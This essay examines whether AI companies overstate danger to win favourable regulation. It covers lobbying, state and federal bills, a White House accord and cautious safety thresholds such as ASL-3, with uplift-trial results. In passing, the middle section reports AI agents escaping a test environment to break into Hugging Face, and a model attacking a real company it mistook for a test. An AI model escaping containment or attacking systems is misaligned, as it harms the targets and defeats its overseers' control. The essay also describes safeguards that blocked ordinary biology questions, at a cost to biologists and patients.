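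The safety argument had changed since GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI worried that spammers and propagandists would misuse its model. A spammer would learn almost nothing useful from the size of GPT-4, but a well-funded laboratory might use the design to build something similar. A company that fears a reckless race between laboratories has a reason to keep the design from rivals, and so does one that wants to outsell them. Outsiders can't distinguish these motives by looking at what OpenAI withheld, so Sutskever's admission is unusually helpful.

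### Closed developers and open-weight rivals

A developer with closed models gains if people believe that open weights are dangerous. Customers may avoid models that anyone can download, and legislators may restrict them. The developer then faces less competition from companies that charge little or nothing for their models. The critics reasonably suspect exaggeration when such a company warns about open models but never explains what someone could do with them that they couldn't do already.

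Some people at closed developers have argued against this interest. In 2024 Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wrote that he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI development or to make it harder and more expensive to deploy large open-source models. His experience with GPT-2 had made him doubt policies that depend on a confident forecast of danger.

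The best reply to the critics is that nobody can recall published weights. A company that finds criminals abusing its online service can close their accounts or withdraw the model. But once it has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies, and some may have trained theirs further to remove the safeguards, much as the Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 to write propaganda.

Delaying a model's release can be better than publishing it immediately, even if the model is probably harmless. Suppose that publishing a model would bring society $10 million in benefits but has a 10% chance of causing $200 million in harm. The expected harm is $20 million, so publishing now has an expected loss of $10 million. Suppose also that a six-month delay costs $2 million of the benefits but lets testers find out for certain whether the model is harmful. The developer then has a 90% chance of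 publishing a harmless model worth $8 million, so waiting has an expected value of $7.2 million.

The result depends on what happens during the six months. If the developer runs no useful tests, it learns nothing from the delay. If someone else publishes an equivalent model after one month, most of the harm happens anyway. A developer therefore has a stronger case for withholding a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, if it is well ahead of its rivals and uses the time to test the model or prepare defences.

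A developer that withholds a model also has to keep its weights secure. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through an online service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

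## Danger as an argument for rules that burden rivals

Secrecy stops rivals from copying a model, but a law might also stop them from training their own. If legislators believe that powerful AI is dangerous, they may make every developer pay for audits or apply for a licence, which some competitors won't be able to afford. Since 2023 critics have accused OpenAI and Anthropic of raising alarm for this purpose. These critics draw, often without saying so, on three pieces of economics that predate both companies by decades.

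### Who gains from a rule

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation because governments can do things for companies that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. He noted that the US airline regulator hadn't allowed in a single new trunk carrier since 1938. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and divides the money equally among five companies. Each company gains $20 million and will gladly pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while hardly any customers will write to a legislator over $1.

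Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win public support. Baptists want the state to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same ban because it closes the legal shops for a day. A politician can please both groups while quoting only the Baptists. The Baptists are sincere and the ban may be a good idea, so finding a bootlegger among a law's supporters doesn't refute the case for the law. Opponents of a ban can also have commercial motives, as when a shop owner who wants to open on Sundays pays for a campaign about personal liberty.

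In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. Suppose a large AI developer sells 100 million units of work at $3 each, and each unit costs it $2, so it earns $100 million. A new rule adds 10 cents to its cost per unit and 50 cents to its smaller rivals' cost, and the rivals raise their prices by 50 cents. The large developer can now charge $3.40 without losing customers. It earns $1.30 a unit, or $130 million, which is $30 million more than before, even after spending $10 million on compliance. In general, a dominant company gains if the rule raises the price at which it can sell the same output by more than it raises the company's average cost.

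### A $10 million rule

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since auditing a model takes about the same work whether it has a thousand customers or a million. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a developer with $50 million in revenue spends 20%. If the smaller developer had expected a 10% profit margin, the rule turns its $5 million profit into a $5 million loss.

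If the rule exempts every developer with less than $500 million in revenue, only large developers pay for it, which slightly favours their smaller challengers. In the pricing example, the large developer's costs would rise by 10 cents while its rivals' prices stayed the same, and its profit would fall from $100 million to $90 million. Anyone who suspects a large developer of seeking regulatory capture through such a bill has to explain why it asked to bear costs that its smaller rivals would avoid.

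A critic can still answer that 0.1% of revenue is too little to prove anyone's sincerity. A challenger also loses the exemption as it grows. A developer with $510 million in revenue would pay about 2% of it, 20 times the giant's share, and a developer that size threatens the giant more than a start-up does. Some duties also can't be met at any cost. Nobody can recall published weights, so a duty to be able to shut down every copy of a model would in effect forbid open weights.

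### The accusers and what they sell

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's terms in *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He described the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit if the government protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in such start-ups and led a funding round that December for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models.

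In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and runs a fund that starts AI companies, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Later that month Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying" to capture AI regulation. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, and strict rules on open weights would have hurt it most.

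David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the most quoted accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California law the company had endorsed exempted companies with under $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to harm them.

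A month later, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude for espionage, LeCun told an alarmed US senator that he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture and were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The report may have had flaws, but it described the misuse of a closed model that Anthropic itself sold, so it would be odd evidence for restricting open ones. At the time, LeCun was about to leave Meta to found a company that Alexander values at $3 billion.

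Uljan Sharka went further than any of them in September 2026, calling the warnings "a big lie that is driving an unreasonable conversation" (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). Sharka is the founder and chief executive of Domyn, a $2 billion European AI company that competes with the American ones.

All five men had a financial or professional interest in looser rules, and the companies they accused had a financial interest in being believed. Since both sides had a motive, the accusations have to be judged on the evidence. Each man claimed that the companies want rules that hurt rivals and exaggerate danger to get them. None of the five produced an internal document showing the exaggeration. The rules the companies asked for are easier to check, because most of them are public.

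### What the companies asked for

The table lists the main proposals that a leading developer made, backed or signed.

| Proposal | Backer | Who was covered | Who was exempt | Did it bind the backer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licences (2023) | OpenAI | Developers of models above a capability threshold | Developers of weaker models | It would have |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic, with reservations | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Cheaper models | It would have |
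| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Everyone else | Yes, by law |
| Embedded evaluators (September 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic at once, other leading developers if governments agree | Developers behind the frontier | Yes, by its own promise |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies | The signatories | Everyone else | Only "morally" |
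| Draft federal bill (October 2026) | Anthropic | Frontier developers | Developers behind the frontier | It would, lightly |

Altman proposed the licences to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. A new agency would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. He asked senators not to hold back small companies and open-source projects, and OpenAI wrote the same month that models below a high threshold should need neither licences nor audits. Nearly every start-up of 2023 would have been exempt. But the threshold depended on capability, not revenue, so a start-up would have needed a licence once its model was as good as OpenAI's, which is when it would have become a serious rival. Of everything in the table, this proposal best fits the theory of capture, because Stigler warned about agencies that decide who may enter a market.

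OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels fits badly with the idea that developers stress danger to win rules that burden rivals. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023, citing documents it had obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to weaken the EU's AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The heavier duties would also have fallen on its smaller competitors, so a company trying to raise rivals' costs had a reason to accept them. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, though he took this back within days. His fears in the Senate were mainly about future systems, while OpenAI's argument to the EU was about an existing one, so the statements don't strictly conflict. Still, OpenAI emphasised danger to the Senate when it had no bill ready, but emphasised safety to the EU when the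 AI Act was already under consideration.

OpenAI later dropped the idea of licensing. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By then Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek all had strong models. OpenAI therefore had more rivals to shut out than in 2023, which made it an odd time to drop licensing if the aim was to block them. A simpler explanation is that by 2025 a licence looked likely to hurt OpenAI more than help it.

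### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed it and argued that Congress should deal with the risks of such models. Google and Meta also objected. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own company, xAI. Anthropic first asked for changes, including one that would mostly keep the state from suing until a disaster had happened or was imminent. After the legislature adopted many of them, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

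Andreessen's firm, Ng and LeCun all campaigned against the bill in the name of start-ups, though few start-ups could have spent $100 million on training one model. Their argument about open weights was better. Many small companies build on models that Meta gives away, and if the bill had made Meta reluctant to publish them, those companies would have lost a free input even though the bill exempted small developers.

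Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His official reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That limit had been the best answer to the charge of regulatory capture.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is milder. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed. OpenAI didn't, and asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had already accepted European or federal safety arrangements. Meta called the law a positive step. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were already publishing safety frameworks of some kind, so the law required little more of them, while a rival without one had slightly more to do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds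 that across the American states up to June 2026, the strictest bills failed and modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Stigler would have expected this pattern, but it also occurs when legislators copy the best existing practice. Such modest laws give a company no reason to exaggerate danger, because they can pass without public alarm.

### Overriding the states

The companies disagreed most openly about whether Congress should override, or preempt, state AI laws. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules in March 2025, and Google and Meta also favoured a single federal approach. When Republicans in Congress proposed to block state AI laws for ten years, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times* and asked for a federal transparency standard first. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to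 remove the ban. Anthropic's opposition is what one would expect from a company that wanted rules mainly to burden rivals, but not from one that cared only about its own costs, because the ban would have stopped state rules that applied to it.

The White House tried again in March 2026 with a plan to override state safety and discrimination laws. The technology industry and venture capitalists praised the plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). In April, OpenAI said it would keep working with the states while there was no federal law, and hoped that their laws would "inform a national framework" (Munis 2026, *Fortune*). Anthropic broke with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers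 on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

The first broad federal AI bill with sponsors from both parties came in June, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the 269-page draft would have blocked state laws on how companies develop models, but not laws on how people use them. The block would have ended after three years (Roll Call, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the legal research group LawAI, judged that the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

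### Campaign money

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour lighter regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) says the fund planned to spend $125 million in 2026, and that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group on the other side of the regulation debate. Meta set up political funds of its own. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

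Anthropic's donation is equally consistent with the company expecting to gain from regulation and with it believing its own warnings. The larger sum, which went to the side that wants fewer rules, is more informative, because if leading developers as a group expected strict rules to make them richer, most of the money would support strict rules. Brockman's donations were personal, but much of his wealth is in OpenAI, and he gave to the side that wants fewer rules while OpenAI's chief executive kept asking for some.

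### The warnings of September 2026

Amodei had already changed his position on federal law in June with the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to "lock in its own dominance" or of using fear as marketing.

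The summer's incidents gave him a stronger case. According to *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026), Hugging Face said on July 16 that AI agents had broken into its website. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and carried out the attack. Nine days after that, Anthropic reported that one of its models had attacked a real company that it took for part of a test, and that another had produced malicious software that ended up in a public library of code. Hussain thinks the sequence suggests a planned publicity campaign, but Hugging Face spoke first, which OpenAI could hardly have arranged. Hussain is more persuasive in citing critics who reply that these were failures to secure a test and don't prove that an AI could take over the internet.

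In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei conceded that the Hugging Face attack had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more skilled swarm of agents could seize the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast rather than a finding, and it assumes that the agents' skill keeps growing at the summer's pace, that misbehaviour doesn't become rarer, and that defenders don't catch up. He offered some support for the first assumption by pointing to AI's growing role in building its successors, but much less for the other two.

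Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading developer with an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same. Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

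Musk replied, "Dario is right," and Altman backed the evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips needed for a faster race, disagreed. According to Hussain, they argued that companies should "run as fast as possible" and slow down only if they felt unsafe.

An agreement to go slower is harder to judge than an audit, because rivals could profit from it even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up with each other, and neither gains customers. If both cut their spending to $6 billion, each saves $4 billion and customers get worse products than they would have had. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. But the developers might make the same cuts for safety, if each wanted to take more care but was afraid to slow down alone. Amodei asked the American government to enable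 the cooperation, and OpenAI then revealed that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that the companies' concern about competition law made many people suspect another motive. Cartels do not usually ask the government first, which is some evidence against that suspicion.

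In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic, which was asking everyone to slow down, was "currently winning that AI race". Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf argued that even if Amodei was sincere, that was no reason to let the industry police itself.

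Whether a limit on the pace of AI development protects the leading developer depends on whom it covers. Suppose the leader's model scores 100, its rival's scores 80, and both improve by 10 points a month. If a law limits everyone to 5 points a month, the gap stays at 20 while the law lasts, and the leader spends less to keep its place. But if the limit applies only to models that score 100 or more, the rival reaches 100 in two months, when the leader is at 110, so the lead has halved. A limit that covers only the most capable models therefore burdens the company that proposes it, provided that company is in fact ahead.

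The two chief executives took their warnings to the United Nations later that month, and Altman attended a meeting of the Security Council on September 23. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, they said the leading models needed regulation and independent tests before release. Experts told the AP that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules, at a time when they needed new capital. Sacks, by then co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

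### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord at length. It sets out four layers of control for each developer. The developer monitors its models for dangerous skills and for break-ins, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement.

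The accord contains no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with the companies instead of regulating them. According to The Straits Times, Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

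The accord doesn't raise rivals' costs, because it applies only to companies that signed it. It fits Stigler's theory in another way, since an industry that writes its own rules with the president's blessing may avoid stricter ones. Sacks treated the matter as settled. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and the text allows for later legislation. The government also had at least one other private arrangement with developers. On September 9 advocates had asked Trump to publish the rules under which the government was reviewing new frontier models. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to the confidential process, which keeps outsiders from telling whether the rules favour anyone.

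Basu also notes that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over one they leave out, so the warning may not be the sales pitch critics complain of, even though it sounds like one. Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling its own shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay didn't leave it short of money.

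### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16 *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers regularly. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

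Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and were dismayed. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives their main objections. Evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or official standards, and the Commerce Department could never set any standards. Bullock expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome inspection. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer and its users, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale.

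The draft would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Anthropic's draft would have gone further and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that the draft would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

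Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on developers' security, on models that escape and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic said the draft put into legal language a framework it had promoted openly since June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which was "not precise enough". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticises a statement in which Cimino added that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new.

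The leak suggests that Anthropic was neither using fear to burden its rivals with costs nor putting the danger first. It asked for cheap, self-certified audits, which a small developer can afford as easily as a large one, and it made it hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. The bill fits a company that wants some rules for everyone and very little government power over itself. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. It had some reason to fear enforcement, since the Trump administration had repeatedly singled it out. Anthropic had shown the same preference for limited government power in 2024, when it asked California not to act before a disaster was at least imminent.

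In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he called for more than the draft had included. His five principles for a federal law include embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had often given up revenue for safety. But an essay is a much weaker commitment than a bill, and Anthropic could not be said to be asking for the speed limits until its lobbyists put them into a draft for Congress.

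By late October Anthropic also seemed able to delay legislation. Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl, a political news outlet, that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Whether Anthropic wanted a stricter or a weaker bill, few small developers could have delayed it.

### Beliefs older than the companies

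Influence of that kind looks like regulatory capture, but it doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI invented the danger. Alexander's best evidence that they didn't is that people with no commercial stake in AI also believe in the danger. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have campaigned on the risk since 2023, while the third, LeCun, has not.

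In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei was debating whether superintelligence might destroy humanity. He can't have adopted the view to protect a company he founded eight years later. This is strong evidence that his belief is sincere, but weak evidence that any particular announcement is accurate. A survey about extinction also doesn't show whether a developer described this year's model accurately.

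The people who gave up the most money have generally called for stronger measures than their former employers did. Coxon left Anthropic, and probably millions of dollars in shares, and called for a pause in development. Amodei proposed pacing, which he said would not halt model training. A month later, *Politico* found that Anthropic was offering Congress an even weaker measure.

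## How cautious safety thresholds produce false alarms

OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthen their safeguards before they know whether a model is dangerous. A developer that does this would issue many warnings that turned out to be wrong, even if it had nothing to gain from alarm. These false alarms can be sincere and sensible. They become overstatements only when someone presents the company's uncertainty about a model as a finding that the model is dangerous.

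### Acting on a 5% chance

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* sets out the "cannot rule out" rule. Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it, so the rule can apply without anyone showing that the model is dangerous. OpenAI has followed the same principle case by case and calls it a precautionary approach.

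A cautious threshold makes sense when a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause society a loss of 100, and putting safeguards on a harmless model would cause a loss of 2. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 100*p* without safeguards and 2(1 − *p*) with them, assuming they work. Safeguards are worthwhile when *p* is above about 2%. At 5%, the expected loss is 5 without safeguards and 1.9 with them, so the developer should add them, even though there is a 95% chance that the alarm is false.

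If a cautious threshold makes each of an honest developer's alarms 95% likely to be false, ten independent alarms have about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of all being false. A dishonest developer that invents every danger will be wrong all ten times. An outsider who initially thought a developer was 20% likely to be dishonest should therefore raise that estimate to only about 29% after ten false alarms in a row.

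One confirmed alarm can be more informative. For example, OpenAI at first did not rule out that Astra was Critical, and later concluded that it was. OpenAI reported that Astra had built a chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer when the computer's browser opened a single file. This result is concrete, although OpenAI was confirming its own alarm.

If false alarms do more harm, so that safeguards on a harmless model cause a loss of 20 instead of 2, the developer should wait until *p* reaches about 17%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives an idea of this harm. At launch, the company blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions, so even people asking about symptoms or lab results could be diverted to a less capable model. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85% in testing, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology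 research or drug development. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Biologists and patients therefore bore much of the burden of the caution, while Anthropic could sell the model to everyone else.

Weak tests also lead to more alarms, because developers can't rule out a danger they can't measure. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models have quickly come to score close to the maximum on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests. Once every new model scores that high, the test no longer helps to distinguish dangerous models from the rest.

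### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level, or ASL. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 safeguards, which add filters to block help with weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. The corresponding capability threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

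In the main experiment, an uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports that the control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of 1.70 times. Every participant made at least one critical error.

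Anthropic had estimated that the risk would be acceptable at an uplift of up to 2.8 times and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. This was reasonable because the groups were so small. Both average scores had a margin of 13 points. If that margin describes the uncertainty in the averages, the true scores could easily have been 20% and 70%, an uplift of 3.5 times, which is above the 2.8 limit.

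The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology design tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, where a score above 0.80 pointed towards ASL-3 and one below 0.50 pointed away from it. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, one fewer than the previous model and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, so it doesn't apply the stronger ones to every new model.

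Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company had planned to use the ASL-3 protections before it had these results. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet determined that the model needed them, partly to gain practice. The report also says that Anthropic may remove them if it finds that Opus 4 is below the threshold. Anthropic's decision to use ASL-3 was therefore weaker evidence of danger than an outsider might assume.

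Press coverage varied. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* explained that Opus 4 hadn't technically passed the threshold. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* had a more alarming headline, but the article mentioned the critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. The label "ASL-3" is easy to misread because it describes the safeguards but sounds like a grade for the model. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, for example, refers to Anthropic treating Opus 4 "as an ASL-3 model". It also complains that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 but hadn't publicly done so.

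### "High" without definitive evidence

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. A model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

OpenAI relied on test questions and expert opinion to assess ChatGPT Agent. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. ChatGPT Agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, while OpenAI's older o3 had averaged 1.5. ChatGPT Agent was no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. Seven outside experts each spent three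 to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that novices would still need practical skills. Some of its mistakes could have set a semi-experienced person back by months.

In *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch judged that the model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had not classed as High. OpenAI answers that its models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could together carry one across it. This reasoning avoids the weakness of comparing each version only with the last, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

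Some headlines left out the uncertainty. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) says "raises" in the headline but "might raise" in the first sentence. Fortune (2025) also led with the danger of bioweapons, but quoted an OpenAI researcher who said "we can't say for sure" that the model could help a novice. *Risky Business*, from the security organisation NTI, praised the classification as a significant step and accurately described it as a precaution against a possible risk.

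OpenAI's *GPT-5* card used almost the same wording for the company's next major model, and OpenAI then extended the approach to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* rated a coding model very capable in that field but below High. For the successor, released in February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* again reports no definitive evidence that the model reaches High, but adds that OpenAI "cannot rule out the possibility". Sam Altman left out that doubt when he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). This time the company's own chief executive overstated the finding, so journalists could mislead their readers even by quoting him accurately.

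### What novices managed in a laboratory

A few weeks after the release of Opus 4, an independent trial began testing whether AI helps novices with real laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5. The models ran without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic code. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

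| Completed the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by outside forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four people with AI and five without it succeeded. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

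The trial suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit in laboratory work and makes a very large one unlikely, but it doesn't show that ASL-3 and High were false alarms. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also weren't skilled at using AI, and 40% of those given it never uploaded a picture for it to analyse. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some tasks, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

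The forecasts show that people can easily overestimate uplift even when they aren't selling AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. On average, respondents predicted that AI would more than double the completion rate. They knew that models had done very well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

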